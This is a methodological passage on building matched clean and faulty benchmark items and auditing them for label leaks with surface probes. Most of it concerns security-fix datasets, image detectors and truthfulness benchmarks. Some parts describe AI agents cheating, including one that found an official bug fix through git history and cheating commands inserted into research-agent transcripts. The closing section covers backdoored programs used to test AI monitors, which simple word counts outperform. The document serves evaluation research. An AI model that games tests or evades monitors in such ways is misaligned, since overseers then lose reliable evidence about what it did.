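### Pairs from real corrections

Testers can use real faults and their repairs instead of inventing faults. In *Beyond the Diff*, Ouchebara and Dupont (2026) collected 14,891 pairs of C or C++ functions (short units of a program), each pair showing a function before and after a security flaw was repaired. The repairs change a median of two statements across their C and C++ data, so the two versions are usually similar.

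Clean versions tend to differ from flawed ones in consistent ways, though. In about a third of the flawed functions, the repair only adds code, such as a missing check, so the clean version is longer. The clean version is also always the later one, and a different programmer may have written the repair.

The labels are often wrong. Programmers often commit a security fix together with unrelated changes, and older datasets marked every function changed in that commit as flawed. Ouchebara and Dupont cite manual audits of three such datasets, in which only 25%, 52% and 60% of the "flawed" labels were correct. Clean labels can be wrong too. In Ouchebara and Dupont's own paired C and C++ data, 9% of the supposedly safe functions later needed another security fix. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) notes that other functions are flawed only because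 of how the rest of the program calls them. A reviewer who sees only the function doesn't have the evidence of such a flaw.

Natural pairs are most useful for checking whether results from planted faults carry over to real ones. They isolate the fault less well, because nobody controlled what else changed.

### What the two versions should share

The table lists what to match, whichever construction the tester uses.

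| What to match | How to match it | A mismatch that reveals the label |
|---|---|---|
| Author or model | The same person or model version makes both changes | Only the faulty report has a paragraph in a model's style |
| Prompt | Identical except for the request for a fault | Only the faulty version's prompt asks for a full explanation |
| Number and position of edits | The same count, in the same lines or paragraphs | Shams fix the introduction and faults change the methods |
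| Length | Equal-sized changes, with additions and cuts equally common in both classes | Faults add sentences and shams delete them |
| File format and processing | The same programs and export settings for both | One class is in PDF and the other in Word format |
| History | The same pattern of commits, dates, tracked changes, logs and regenerated outputs | Only the faulty version has a late commit |

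Mismatched file formats have misled research on detecting fake images. In GenImage, a widely used collection, the real photos are JPEG files, which lose some detail when compressed, while the generated images are PNG files, which lose none. *Fake or JPEG?* (2024) took detectors trained on GenImage and tested them on uncompressed real photos from another collection. The more the researchers compressed these photos, the more often the detectors correctly classified them as real, so the detectors had partly learned to recognise JPEG compression. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) reports that the same mismatch made one detector appear to improve when the images were compressed. Uluirmak and Kurban avoid the problem by choosing a format and a compression quality at random for each source photo, then using both for every version of that photo.

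The tester should also choose the base items before finding out which ones can carry a fault. The simplest way is to fix the list, try to build both versions of every item, and drop the pair if either version can't be built. The tester should report how many items were dropped, because the remaining ones may be unusually easy to sabotage, and the results apply only to items like them.

When a faulty item has no partner, a clean item from the same task is a second-best choice. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) used this approach in combining eleven collections of cheating by AI models. The clean item roughly matches the faulty one in topic, but it can't match everything that a shared original would.

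### Editing history

An AI agent that reviews a repository can usually read its history as well as its current files. In one case in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026), an agent asked to repair a bug searched the saved history for the bug report's number and found the official repair with a single command. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) compares eight models' scores on 300 bug-repair tasks before and after later commits were removed. None of the models scored higher afterwards, and the largest drop was 8.0 percentage points.

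Moving a repository back to an earlier commit in git, the program that records its history, doesn't remove the later work. The public test environments examined in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) could still hold later commits, other branches, and git's log of where each branch used to point. If a tester keeps both twins as branches of one repository, an agent can compare them directly and see the fault.

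The tester can delete the commit history and give each version a single commit, as the patching benchmark does by default. This is thorough, but it removes evidence that a real auditor would use. Alternatively, the tester can keep the history and give both twins the same late commit. To imitate an analyst who cheated from the start, the tester can rewrite the earlier commits so that the disputed line is in its final form when the file first appears. The tester should then rewrite the clean twin's history in the same way.

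Logs and outputs also have to agree with the altered work. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, inserted cheating commands into transcripts of AI agents doing machine-learning research. These commands would have changed what later commands printed, so a language model rewrote only the affected outputs. Two other models checked that the inserted commands were cheating and that the later outputs were consistent with them, and people settled the disagreements. Every transcript in the finished benchmark contains cheating. A clean twin would need the same number of inserted harmless commands, and the same model would have to rewrite a similar number of outputs. Rerunning the work is better when it takes little compute, because the computer then produces the correct outputs.

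### A worked example: three lines in a repository

The repository for the sleep study contains the analysts' original plan, the data, an analysis script, a report and a file of captions. The script produces a results table, a chart and a log, and fills in the report's numbers. As before, the planned minimum is five recorded nights and the falsified one is ten. All the numbers are invented.

If the original files express the five-night rule as "four or fewer", the tester can make a harmless edit that looks much like the fault.

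| Line | Untouched original | Clean twin | Faulty version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script: keep volunteers if | nights > 4 | nights >= 5 | nights >= 10 |
| Report: we excluded anyone with | four or fewer nights | fewer than five nights | fewer than ten nights |
| Caption: excludes anyone with | four or fewer nights | fewer than five nights | fewer than ten nights |

The plan stays the same in both versions, so a careful reviewer can still catch the false rule.

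The tester builds the pair as follows:

1. Copy the repository, as it stood after the February commits, into two separate folders.
2. Make the three replacements in each copy with the same editor.
3. Delete the old outputs and rerun the script in both copies, on the same machine and with the same software and random seed.
4. Save the changes in each copy as one commit dated 19 March, with the message "Update exclusion rule and rerun". Git stores two dates for each commit, one for when the author wrote the change and one for when someone saved it to the history, and both have to match.
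5. Move each version to its own clean environment and confirm that it contains no leftovers from the other.

Some differences remain.

| Feature | Clean twin | Faulty version | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum nights | 5 | 10 | Keep: this is the fault |
| Volunteers analysed | 364 | 282 | Keep: a result of the fault |
| App users among them | 180 | 115 | Keep: a result of the fault |
| Estimated benefit | 2 minutes | 9 minutes | Keep: a result of the fault |
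| Length of the three lines | One character longer | One character shorter | Balance across other pairs |
| Running time in the log | 41 seconds | 38 seconds | Delete from both |
| Files in the last commit | 6 | 6 | Already matched |

The lengths differ by one character because "ten" is one character shorter than "five" on each of two lines, while "10" is one character longer than "5". This is trivial in one pair, but a program could exploit it if every pair had the same fault. Including studies in which the false rule lowers the threshold would reverse the difference in some pairs.

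The last commit still shows the script changing from "nights > 4" to "nights >= 10". A reviewer who reads that commit has found real evidence of the fault, and could do the same at work. To test whether reviewers can find the fault from the finished files alone, the tester needs to give both versions a single-commit history.

### Checking each pair

Before using a pair, the tester should confirm that the clean version is sound. For the sleep study, an expert reads the original, and rerunning the clean twin should give the same 364 volunteers and two-minute benefit. If either figure changes, the sham edit wasn't harmless. Wu and colleagues ran a similar check on their repositories with one, five or ten bugs. Undoing all the planted changes restored the original score exactly in every repository.

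The planted change also has to cause a real fault. Wu and colleagues reran each altered repository and kept it only if the program crashed or its score got worse by more than three standard deviations of the clean program's normal scores. If a clean program averages 0.800 with a standard deviation of 0.004, the faulty one has to score below 0.788. They also tested each change alone on the clean repository, which separated the real bugs from edits that had no effect.

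A lower score doesn't prove that a change is an error. Wu and colleagues say their most realistic bugs are typically plausible but poor modelling choices, and a reviewer could reasonably accept some of them. The sleep study avoids this ambiguity because the plan states the correct rule.

For written answers and papers, people usually have to judge whether the altered version is really faulty. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a manual check of 64 corrupted answers to hard prompts found that 92.2% were invalid. Dycke and Gurevych's annotators judged that 90.2% of the planted edits they examined damaged the paper's soundness, and that 79.4% were minimal. If 8% of the items labelled faulty are actually sound, a detector that flags only real faults can't have a measured sensitivity above 92%.

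Finally, a program should compare the two versions character by character and list every difference. For the sleep study, it should find one changed number or word in each of the three edited lines, plus the expected changes in the outputs. The comparison also shows when the editor failed to plant a fault. In *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (2026), models initially trained to return buggy versions of whole programs often returned the program unchanged. Training them to write only the changes worked better.

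### When the test items are broken

*The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) shows what can happen without these checks. To test how well language models judge answers in Turkish, Ballı had the model DeepSeek write one faithful answer and one false answer for each of several hundred short Turkish texts. Three models then tried to pick the faithful one. One of them, GLM, was right about 64% of the time in Turkish and 96% of the time on an existing English test.

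The 32-point gap looked solid because it appeared with 50 items and persisted with 500. GLM scored 100% when Gemini wrote the false answers instead of DeepSeek, so GLM seemed to have trouble specifically with DeepSeek's writing.

Ballı then read some of the answers and found that a setting meant for the judges' one-letter verdicts had also cut off DeepSeek's answers after five tokens (words or pieces of words). Of the false answers, 81.0% were the start of a conversational phrase such as "Of course", 12.2% were exact copies of the faithful answer, and the rest were other fragments. With the setting corrected, 98.8% of the false answers were usable and GLM scored 100%. Neither the larger sample nor the change of writer had exposed the problem, because Ballı had looked only at the judges' scores in both cases.

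Ballı contrasts this with false answers made by a fixed rule. A script was set to change the first number in each of 50 Turkish sentences, but Ballı had it skip sentences at random, which left 20 unchanged. Comparing each result with its source sentence identified all 20 unchanged sentences and passed the other 30. Ballı concludes that deterministic changes to a known answer can be checked item by item, whereas false answers written by a model have no such mechanical check.

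The contrast is somewhat overstated. A string comparison easily detects a skipped change, so the demonstration was an easy test. The same comparison would have found the exact copies among DeepSeek's answers, and a word count would have raised suspicion about the others, which averaged about two words, compared with 47 for Gemini's. But neither check can show whether a fluent, full-length answer is false. When a script changes a number in a correct sentence, the tester knows what changed and what the number should have been.

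A change that is easy to check can still be badly matched. *BabelJudge* (2026) includes rules that drop the last sentences of an answer or pad it with repeated ones. A program can verify both changes perfectly, but both alter the answer's length. One compromise is to have a model write only a replacement for a marked passage and let a script insert it. Everything outside the passage is then identical, so a person only has to judge the passage.

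For answers written entirely by a model, Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 items from each combination of writer, language and prompt before calculating any results. If a share p of the items is broken, the number to read for a chance C of seeing at least one is:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

To have a 99% chance of finding at least one broken item, a reader needs to check 13 items when 30% are broken and 44 when 10% are. Reading 15 items is therefore a good way to find a failure that affects much of the collection, but if only 1% of the items are broken, those 15 have just a 14% chance of including one.

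### Showing each reviewer one version

A reviewer who sees both twins can look for the place where they differ, which is much easier than finding a fault in a single report. Comparing the two versions can also help the reviewer understand the fault. According to *Mono* (2025), human experts often recognise a security flaw only after seeing its repair. Comparison helps models too. Quan and colleagues cite earlier evidence that detection on TRACE improves when the judge sees contrasting transcripts together.

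Each human reviewer should therefore see only one version of each item. Suppose there are 40 sleep studies, each with a clean and a faulty version. The tester makes two lists:

| | Studies 1–20 | Studies 21–40 |
|---|---|---|
| List 1 | Faulty | Clean |
| List 2 | Clean | Faulty |

Half of the reviewers get one list and half get the other, with the reports in random order. This *counterbalancing* means that every study appears equally often in its faulty and clean versions, and every reviewer sees 20 of each. Nobody tells the reviewers that twins exist or how many reports are faulty.

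To see why this works, let A and B be the average flag rates that studies 1–20 and 21–40 would get without a planted fault. Let R₁ and R₂ be the amounts by which the reviewers of each list are stricter than average, and let F be the effect of the fault. If these simply add up, then:

average for faulty versions = ½[(A + R₁ + F) + (B + R₂ + F)]

average for clean versions = ½[(B + R₁) + (A + R₂)]

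The difference is F, even if one half of the studies looks more suspicious or one group of reviewers is stricter. A tester who adds the untouched originals as a third version needs three lists, so that each study appears once in every version.

The same language model can judge both versions if each judgement starts in a fresh session with no stored memory, so that it can't compare them. An agent that can open files also needs a separate environment for each version, containing neither the other version nor any notes from the earlier session.

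If a detector learns from examples and its training data includes the clean twin of a faulty test report, it has already seen nearly the whole report. Ouchebara and Dupont found that, for half the flawed functions in their C and C++ test set, a random split would put the repaired version in the training data. Uluirmak and Kurban prevented this by assigning each source photo to training or testing before they made any edits, so all its versions stayed together.

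## Predicting the label from surface features alone

Even in carefully built pairs, the faulty and clean versions may differ in ways that nobody thought to match. A tester can find some of these differences with a *surface probe*, a simple classifier that tries to predict whether an item is faulty from features that aren't part of the fault, such as length or punctuation. If the probe succeeds, a detector could do well on the same test without finding any faults.

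### How to run the audit

Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, audited fourteen existing benchmarks with a surface probe. The same procedure suits clean twins:

1. Choose features that can't encode the fault. For the sleep-study reports, these might be the word count, the average sentence length, the number of curly quotation marks and the date of the last commit. The number of volunteers analysed is unsuitable, because the false exclusion rule changes it and a good reviewer should notice.
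2. Fit a simple classifier, such as a logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight and adds up the results.
3. Divide the pairs into five groups, train on four and score the fifth, then rotate until every item has a score. Both members of a pair stay in the same group.
4. Repeat the whole procedure with shuffled labels, to see what score the probe reaches by luck.
5. Resample the pairs to get a margin of error.

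If twins could land in different groups, a flexible classifier would often be tested on an item after being trained on its near-copy, which has the opposite label. A classifier that copies the label of the most similar training item would then be wrong almost every time, and the tester could miss a real artifact.

To shuffle the labels, the tester flips a coin for each pair and swaps "faulty" and "clean" if it lands heads. Each pair still has one item of each kind, but the labels are now uninformative. The average score over thousands of shuffles is the *shuffled-label score*, the baseline for the score with the real labels. If k out of B shuffles give a score at least as high as the real labels do, the p-value is (k + 1) / (B + 1), so 10,000 shuffles can give a p-value as low as 0.0001.

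The tester estimates the score's margin of error with the bootstrap, which involves drawing pairs at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original set, recalculating the score, and repeating this many times. The middle 95% of these scores form the 95% confidence interval. The tester should draw whole pairs rather than single items because twins share a topic and usually an author, so they aren't independent.

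### How many items the audit needs

A probe's 58% accuracy may be due to an artifact or to chance. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, work out the statistics for any classifier used to tell two samples apart. If the samples come from the same distribution, each prediction on a held-out item has a 50% chance of being right, so the accuracy on n held-out items has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1 / (2√n).

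| Held-out items | Standard deviation under guessing | Distance of 58% from chance | Probability of 58% or more by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 1.6 standard deviations | About 7% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 5.1 standard deviations | Less than one in a million |

So 58% is weak evidence of an artifact on 100 items and very strong evidence on 1,000.

The same reasoning gives the test's power, the chance that it notices an artifact that really exists. Suppose the probe's true accuracy is ½ + ε. A test at the 5% significance level raises the alarm when the measured accuracy exceeds ½ + z / (2√n), with z = 1.645. The measured accuracy varies around ½ + ε with a variance of (¼ − ε²) / n, so the chance that it passes the alarm level is approximately:

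power = Φ[(ε√n − z/2) / √(¼ − ε²)]

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. For a true accuracy of 58%, the power is 48% with 100 held-out items and over 99.9% with 1,000. An 80% chance of detecting the artifact takes about 240 items. If the probe's true accuracy is only 53%, it takes about 1,700, more than many planted-fault tests contain. A "not significant" result from a small test is therefore only weak evidence that there is no artifact.

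The formula also assumes that the held-out items are independent, but twins are not. If the probe predicts the same label for both twins, it gets exactly one right, so the pair adds no chance variation to the score. If it always predicts opposite labels, it gets both right or both wrong, so 100 items amount to only 50 coin tosses and 58% is 1.1 standard deviations above chance. Swapping labels within pairs accounts for both cases, so the tester should use the swaps to judge the result and the formula to plan the size of the test.

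Very large tests have the opposite problem, because they can detect leaks too small to matter. Namjoo and colleagues' probe has an AUROC of 0.509 on the 3,676 texts of PIQA, a benchmark of everyday physical reasoning. The p-value of 0.021 is some evidence of a difference, but a detector would gain almost nothing from it. Testers should report the size of the leak as well as its significance.

### Answers without questions

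Surface probes grew out of *partial-input baselines*, classifiers that see only part of each item. In a language-inference dataset, each item has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the task is to say whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Gururangan and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone, which should not be enough to determine the answer, and it was right 67% of the time, compared with about a third for guessing. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) got 70% with BERT, compared with 88% when BERT saw both sentences.

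Namjoo and colleagues restrict the input much further. Their probe doesn't use the question, and it reduces each answer to six numbers: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how often it hedges with words like "probably", its word count, its average word length, and how varied its vocabulary is. They began with TruthfulQA, a popular test of whether language models repeat common misconceptions. The current version has 790 questions, each with one true and one false answer.

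The probe identified true answers with an accuracy of 0.689 and an AUROC of 0.715. With shuffled labels, the AUROC averaged 0.497 with a standard deviation of 0.017, so chance can't explain the result. Most of the signal came from negation. The word "no" appears in 195 true answers and 49 false ones, and "nothing" appears in 61 true answers and no false ones. Without the two negation features, the AUROC fell to 0.592.

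It is debatable whether negation belongs among features that can't encode the fault. The questions are about misconceptions, so the true answer is often that nothing happens, or that there is no such thing. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that a general test of truthfulness shouldn't leak so much through the form of the answers. That seems right for a model that someone wants to use elsewhere, where true statements don't tend to begin with "no". Still, 0.715 partly reflects the subject matter, whereas a leak through line breaks would come only from how the test was built.

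Length is a clearer case in HaluEval QA, which pairs correct answers with made-up ones. The made-up answers average 11.2 words, and the correct ones average 2.3. Removing the features for length and word variety lowers the probe's AUROC from 0.973 to 0.544. Another benchmark, HaluBench, has the same problem because 10,000 of its 14,900 items are copied from HaluEval QA. The probe's AUROC on those items is 0.971. Length explains less in MedHallu, a set of medical answers, where word count alone gives an AUROC of 0.710 and all six features give 0.821.

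| Benchmark | Texts | Accuracy | AUROC | AUROC with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval QA | 20,000 | 0.944 | 0.973 | 0.499 ± 0.006 |
| MedHallu | 20,000 | 0.742 | 0.821 | 0.499 ± 0.005 |
| TruthfulQA | 1,580 | 0.689 | 0.715 | 0.497 ± 0.017 |
| SNLI (language inference) | 6,607 | 0.558 | 0.591 | 0.498 ± 0.010 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 2,000 | 0.750 | 0.542 | 0.499 ± 0.009 |
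| RTE (language inference) | 277 | 0.487 | 0.500 | 0.493 ± 0.046 |

Accuracy can mislead when the classes differ in size. In OpenBookQA, three quarters of the answer options are wrong, so a probe that labels every option as wrong scores 75%. The AUROC of 0.542 shows that the surface features predict the label only weakly. For RTE, the shuffled scores vary so much that a moderate leak could easily go unnoticed.

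### Removing the pairs that leak

*Audit-Prune*, Namjoo and colleagues' repair method, deletes the pairs that do most to give the answers away. For each pair and each feature, it calculates the gap between the true and the false answer, measured in standard deviations. It also calculates the average gap across all pairs. A pair's score is then:

score = sum of |weight of the feature| × |the pair's gap|

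The sum includes only features where the pair's gap is in the same direction as the average gap, so a high-scoring pair strengthens a pattern the probe relies on.

In a made-up example, suppose true answers contain more negations and more words on average, and the probe gives negation a weight of 0.9 and length a weight of 0.2. In one pair, the true answer is 2 standard deviations higher on negation but 1 lower on length. Only negation differs in the same direction as the average, so only negation counts, and the score is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. In another pair, the true answer is 1 standard deviation lower on negation and 1.5 higher on length, so only length counts, and the score is 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3. The first pair is a much better candidate for deletion.

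The program deletes the highest-scoring pair, refits the probe, recalculates every score and repeats until the AUROC falls to a chosen limit. It then restores any deleted pair that doesn't push the AUROC back above the limit. When Namjoo and colleagues scored the pairs only once and deleted them in that order, without refitting, they couldn't get the AUROC below 0.583.

With a limit of 0.53, Audit-Prune kept 476 of the 790 pairs, including 89 that it had first deleted and then restored. The AUROC on the cleaned set was 0.528 (interval 0.503 to 0.557, p = 0.048). AFLite, an older method that deletes the items a classifier based on a language model's representations classifies most easily, left an AUROC of 0.603 in a set of the same size.

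Namjoo and colleagues also tested whether cleaning helps a classifier trained on the data. They had a language model write 131 new pairs in which the false answer has the negations, hedging and extra length that usually mark a true answer in TruthfulQA. They then trained simple classifiers on the internal representations of nine language models. For five of the models, the classifier did significantly better on the new pairs after training on the cleaned set than after training on the full one. With Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy rose from 27% to 45%, where guessing gives 50%. Training on a random set of 476 pairs gave 24%, so the smaller size of the cleaned set doesn't explain the gain. On 131 ordinary pairs, cleaning made no significant difference for any model.

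However, the six-feature probe got all 131 reversed pairs wrong even after training on the cleaned set. An AUROC of 0.528 means the pattern is too weak to be much use on typical TruthfulQA answers, but the probe still learned its direction, and the new pairs were extreme enough for the direction to decide every case. Pooled scores can also hide small differences that have the same direction in every pair, as the eight-word example showed, so a tester with twins should check how often the probe scores the faulty twin higher.

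Pruning removed 40% of the items in this case, and did so unevenly. The cleaned set keeps all 11 pairs in one category about locations but only 1 of 10 on politics and 3 of 16 on nutrition. Fourteen language models rank in roughly the same order on the cleaned set as on the full set (a rank correlation of 0.915), though the match is slightly weaker than for a typical random subset of the same size (0.961). Losing items would be a bigger problem for a planted-fault test, because each pair may have taken hours to build and a smaller test has less power to find the leaks that remain. If some kind of fault always leaves a trace, pruning may also remove most examples of that fault.

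The alternative is to rewrite the items so that the cues no longer predict the label, for example by adding better sham edits. This keeps the sample size, but someone has to check that each sound item is still sound and each faulty one still faulty. When Namjoo and colleagues made their reversed pairs, they had a language model add negations to false answers, which sometimes made the answers true, as in a statement that the Great Wall is *not* visible from the Moon. They revised the instructions, generated 240 candidates in all and ended up with 131 pairs. They were asking for unusually strong cues, so milder rewriting should fail less often. For a test with clean twins, rewriting still seems the better first step, with pruning kept for the few pairs that nobody can fix.

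### Line breaks in machine-written text

In tests of software that detects machine-written text, formatting has revealed the labels. Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, examined ten collections of scientific abstracts, introductions and peer reviews. Their probe used 27 features that don't depend on which words a text contains, such as sentence length, the share of digits and the number of line breaks. Its macro-F1 (a score from 0 to 1 that gives both classes equal weight) ranged from 0.833 to 0.997.

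In three collections of preprint abstracts, four formatting features were enough to distinguish human from machine-written abstracts with an AUROC between 0.943 and 0.997. The human abstracts kept the line breaks of their source files, at about 76 characters per line, while the model usually produced its abstracts as a single block. In two of the collections, every human abstract contained a double space, compared with about 2% of the machine-written ones, so searching for a double space would classify nearly every abstract in those collections correctly.

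Voznyuk and Grabovoy then gave all the texts the same formatting, with single spaces, no line breaks and plain quotation marks. The probe's macro-F1 on the three collections of preprint abstracts had been between 0.951 and 0.997, and it fell to about 0.74. It hardly changed on the other seven collections.

Three of those other collections leak the label through vocabulary rather than formatting. Formatting barely predicts the label there (AUROC 0.52 to 0.55), but a classifier that counts words and two-word phrases scores above 0.99. The machine-written and human-written texts use different words, and cleaning up the formatting can't change that. Voznyuk and Grabovoy treat the vocabulary as legitimate evidence, since these detectors are meant to recognise machine writing. In a planted-fault test it would be an artifact, because a report isn't wrong just because a machine wrote it.

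### Pictures with matched processing

Besides differing in file format, the real and generated pictures in the GenImage collection differ in size, because each generator produces one fixed size while photos vary. *Fake or JPEG?* retrained two detectors on photos and generated pictures with the same compression quality and similar dimensions. Average accuracy across the eight generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for one detector and from 74.1% to 85.8% for the other, even though matching had cut the training set from about 320,000 pictures to 75,000. Accuracy fell by about 7 points on one generator whose pictures were the same size as the fakes used in training, probably because size had helped identify them before the matching.

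Rajan, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images*, give every photo a fake twin by passing it through an image generator's autoencoder and labeling the reconstruction fake. The two pictures have the same size and content, but the reconstruction has the marks that the generator's decoder leaves in all its output. An earlier detector was trained on fakes of 256 × 256 pixels and photos that were often larger. Training cropped every picture and resized it to 256 × 256, which could only enlarge the fakes but shrank many of the photos. As a result, resizing a picture could change the detector's classification of it.

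Uluirmak and Kurban also passed photos through an autoencoder for the sham edits described earlier, but they counted the results as *clean* because they were testing for replaced backgrounds. The decoder's marks, which are the target in the other test, are an artifact in theirs. A tester therefore has to decide what counts as the fault before choosing the features for a probe.

Matching the content helped in other work too. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) reports about 20% higher balanced accuracy with fakes that showed the same things as the real photos than with fakes generated from text descriptions. But a close match can narrow what a detector learns. *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection* (2025) repeated Rajan and colleagues' approach and found that detectors trained on one autoencoder's reconstructions recognised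 pictures from generators that use that autoencoder but did poorly on others. *Reduce the Artifacts Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) makes the same criticism of relying on a single source of reconstructions. Joshi and He criticised minimal edits to text on similar grounds.

Even these twins still differed systematically. The autoencoder puts back some of the fine detail that JPEG compression had removed, so the reconstruction has more of it than the original. In *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable*, Chen, Xi and colleagues (2025) found that one existing detector caught 93% of reconstructions that looked identical to the photos, but far fewer once the researchers removed a little of the finest detail. Removing it may also have destroyed genuine marks of the decoder, though Chen and colleagues doubt that this accounts for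 the whole drop. To correct the difference, they copy the finest detail from each photo into its reconstruction and then blend the two pictures slightly. A detector trained on these pairs did better on eight benchmarks, with a gain of 7.2% on pictures collected from the internet.

### A leaky test and an honest detector

A successful probe shows that a shortcut exists in the data, but a particular detector may not use it. To find out, the tester has to change the cue while keeping the fault the same and see whether the detector's answer changes.

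Voznyuk and Grabovoy did this with three public detectors that had not been trained on any of the ten collections. They re-wrapped the lines of machine-written texts to look like human ones, without changing a word. As a sham edit, they re-wrapped the same texts in the usual machine style. On the preprint abstracts, the human formatting reversed between 42% and 58% of one detector's correct decisions, beyond the sham edit's effect. It affected a second detector less and left the third's average suspicion score almost unchanged. In one further collection, where the machine-written texts were the ones with line breaks, the first detector reacted in the opposite direction, as expected if line breaks were the cause.

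Some detectors can't use the formatting cue. The language model DeBERTa discards line breaks and repeated spaces before it processes a text, whereas RoBERTa keeps them. After training on the same preprint abstracts, RoBERTa scored above 0.99 on all three collections and DeBERTa between 0.69 and 0.77. But on four collections without the formatting difference, RoBERTa put every text in the same class. When Voznyuk and Grabovoy standardised the formatting before training, RoBERTa's average score on those four rose from 0.33 to 0.65.

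*How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* gives a similar example for pictures. Its detectors aren't trained on GenImage, so they couldn't have learned the collection's mismatch in file formats. Compressing all the pictures the same way changed the detectors' AUROCs by 0.01 or less. As mentioned earlier, the mismatch did more to distort the results on further compression.

The clearest evidence for planted faults comes from *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026), which studied a task where a judge is given the log of an AI agent and has to name the step where things went wrong. In 311 logs of an agent playing a text game, the benchmark's makers had planted an error by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step and then letting the agent continue. After that step, the logs no longer recorded the agent's reasoning. A rule that ignores what the text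 says and names the last step with any recorded reasoning is right in 310 of the 311 logs.

GPT-4.1 was right in only 58.8% of cases, which suggests that it wasn't using the rule. Xu and Gao then filled the empty steps with plausible reasoning, so that it ran to the end of the log. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 had correctly named the faulty step 361 times between them, and none of those answers moved to the new last step. Their accuracy fell by 4 and 9 points. Xu and Gao had also trained smaller models on the benchmark's own labels. These models scored 99.7% or more on the original logs, which would have put them far ahead of GPT-4.1 on a leaderboard, but they lost between 31 and 99 points on the altered logs.

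A leak can also determine which detector ranks higher when a test mixes planted and natural faults. On another benchmark, Xu and Gao compared GPT-4.1 with a classifier that reads each turn of the log separately. Each found 82 of 163 errors, but the classifier found 66% of the planted errors and 20% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% and 55%. With a few more planted errors in the test, the classifier would have found more errors than GPT-4.1. The type of task may explain part of this difference, since every failure in a coding task was planted and most failures in the agentic tasks were natural.

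Sometimes the probe exposes a problem with the labels themselves. According to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), replaying the logs could verify a decisive step for only 11.1% of failures in one benchmark. For the rest, annotators had followed a convention, usually marking the point where the agent gave up. Rules based only on a step's position performed well on the whole benchmark but close to chance on the verified failures.

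A probe's score is still a useful warning that a detector may rely on formatting. Across Voznyuk and Grabovoy's ten collections, the score had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the first detector's reliance on formatting. The score did not predict how much worse detectors trained on a collection would do on other collections. Ten collections is a small sample for either conclusion.

### A low score and a hidden shortcut

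Feng and colleagues show how a dataset can pass these audits and still be trivial to solve. They added one code word to the premise and another to the hypothesis of each language-inference item. A with B means "implies", A with F means "contradicts", A with D means "neither", and so on. Each code word appears equally often with each label, so it doesn't help a classifier that sees only one sentence, but a classifier that sees both can use the pair of code words to get every answer right without understanding either sentence.

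The same thing could happen in the sleep study. Suppose that in each class, half the reports have a last commit in February and half in March, and the dates in the results table captions are split the same way. But the two months always match in the clean reports and never match in the faulty ones. A logistic regression on both months can't do better than guessing, because neither month predicts the label, alone or added to the other. Adding a feature for whether the months match would make it right every time.

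Feng and colleagues also found such combinations in real data. When they gave BERT the hypothesis and only the last noun of the premise, accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, which means BERT solved 15% of the items it had got wrong from the hypothesis alone. In one case the extra word was "camera" and the hypothesis was that a boy is crying. Nothing about a camera contradicts crying, but in the training data, hypotheses about crying children had often followed premises about children smiling at a camera.

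A low score can also mean that the features were too crude. On SNLI, Namjoo and colleagues' six features give an accuracy of 0.558 on a two-way choice. BERT reached 70% on the same dataset from the hypothesis alone, even though it had to choose among three labels, which is harder. For code, simple features did better than most AI monitors on the backdoored programs that Debsarkar and Nahata studied. Testers should therefore try several probes and list the features each one used, so that readers know which shortcuts the audit could have found.

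A probe that gives the whole text to a powerful language model may predict the label by finding the fault itself rather than by using surface features. If two reports differ only in the exclusion rule, a classifier that understands them should tell them apart every time. Namjoo and colleagues cite a language model that learned to pick the true TruthfulQA answer 83% of the time without seeing the question, but some of that accuracy may come from knowing the facts. Xu and Gao have the same difficulty with a classifier that found all 311 planted errors by reading one step at a time. The faulty steps might carry traces of the planting, or they might state the mistake so plainly that a careful reader would spot it from the step alone.

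Hiding the fault from the stronger probe partly solves the problem. In the sleep study, the tester would blank out the three edited lines in both versions, along with every number that depends on them, and let the model read the rest. Any success at predicting the label would then have to come from something other than the exclusion rule.

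## Honest and backdoored programs rebuilt with matched authors

A surface probe can show that a dataset leaks its labels, but not which part of the dataset's construction causes the leak. To find the cause in a dataset of honest and backdoored programs, Debsarkar and Nahata rebuilt it with matched authors and measured how well the probe could still predict the labels.

The dataset is meant for testing *monitors*, AI models that read another model's code and give it a suspicion score so that a person can inspect the most suspicious code. It contains solutions to competitive-programming problems. People wrote the honest solutions, and language models wrote the *backdoored* ones, which pass the problem's public tests but give a wrong answer on some other input.

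### A word count that beats most monitors

The main probe is a *bag-of-words* classifier, a logistic regression based on how often each word and each pair of neighbouring words appears in a program. Debsarkar and Nahata first removed the comments, because the comment symbol appeared in 68.5% of the faulty programs and 17.6% of the honest ones. They trained the probe on 1,209 problems, each with one honest and one faulty solution, then ran it on 1,375 programs, 172 of them faulty, for other problems.

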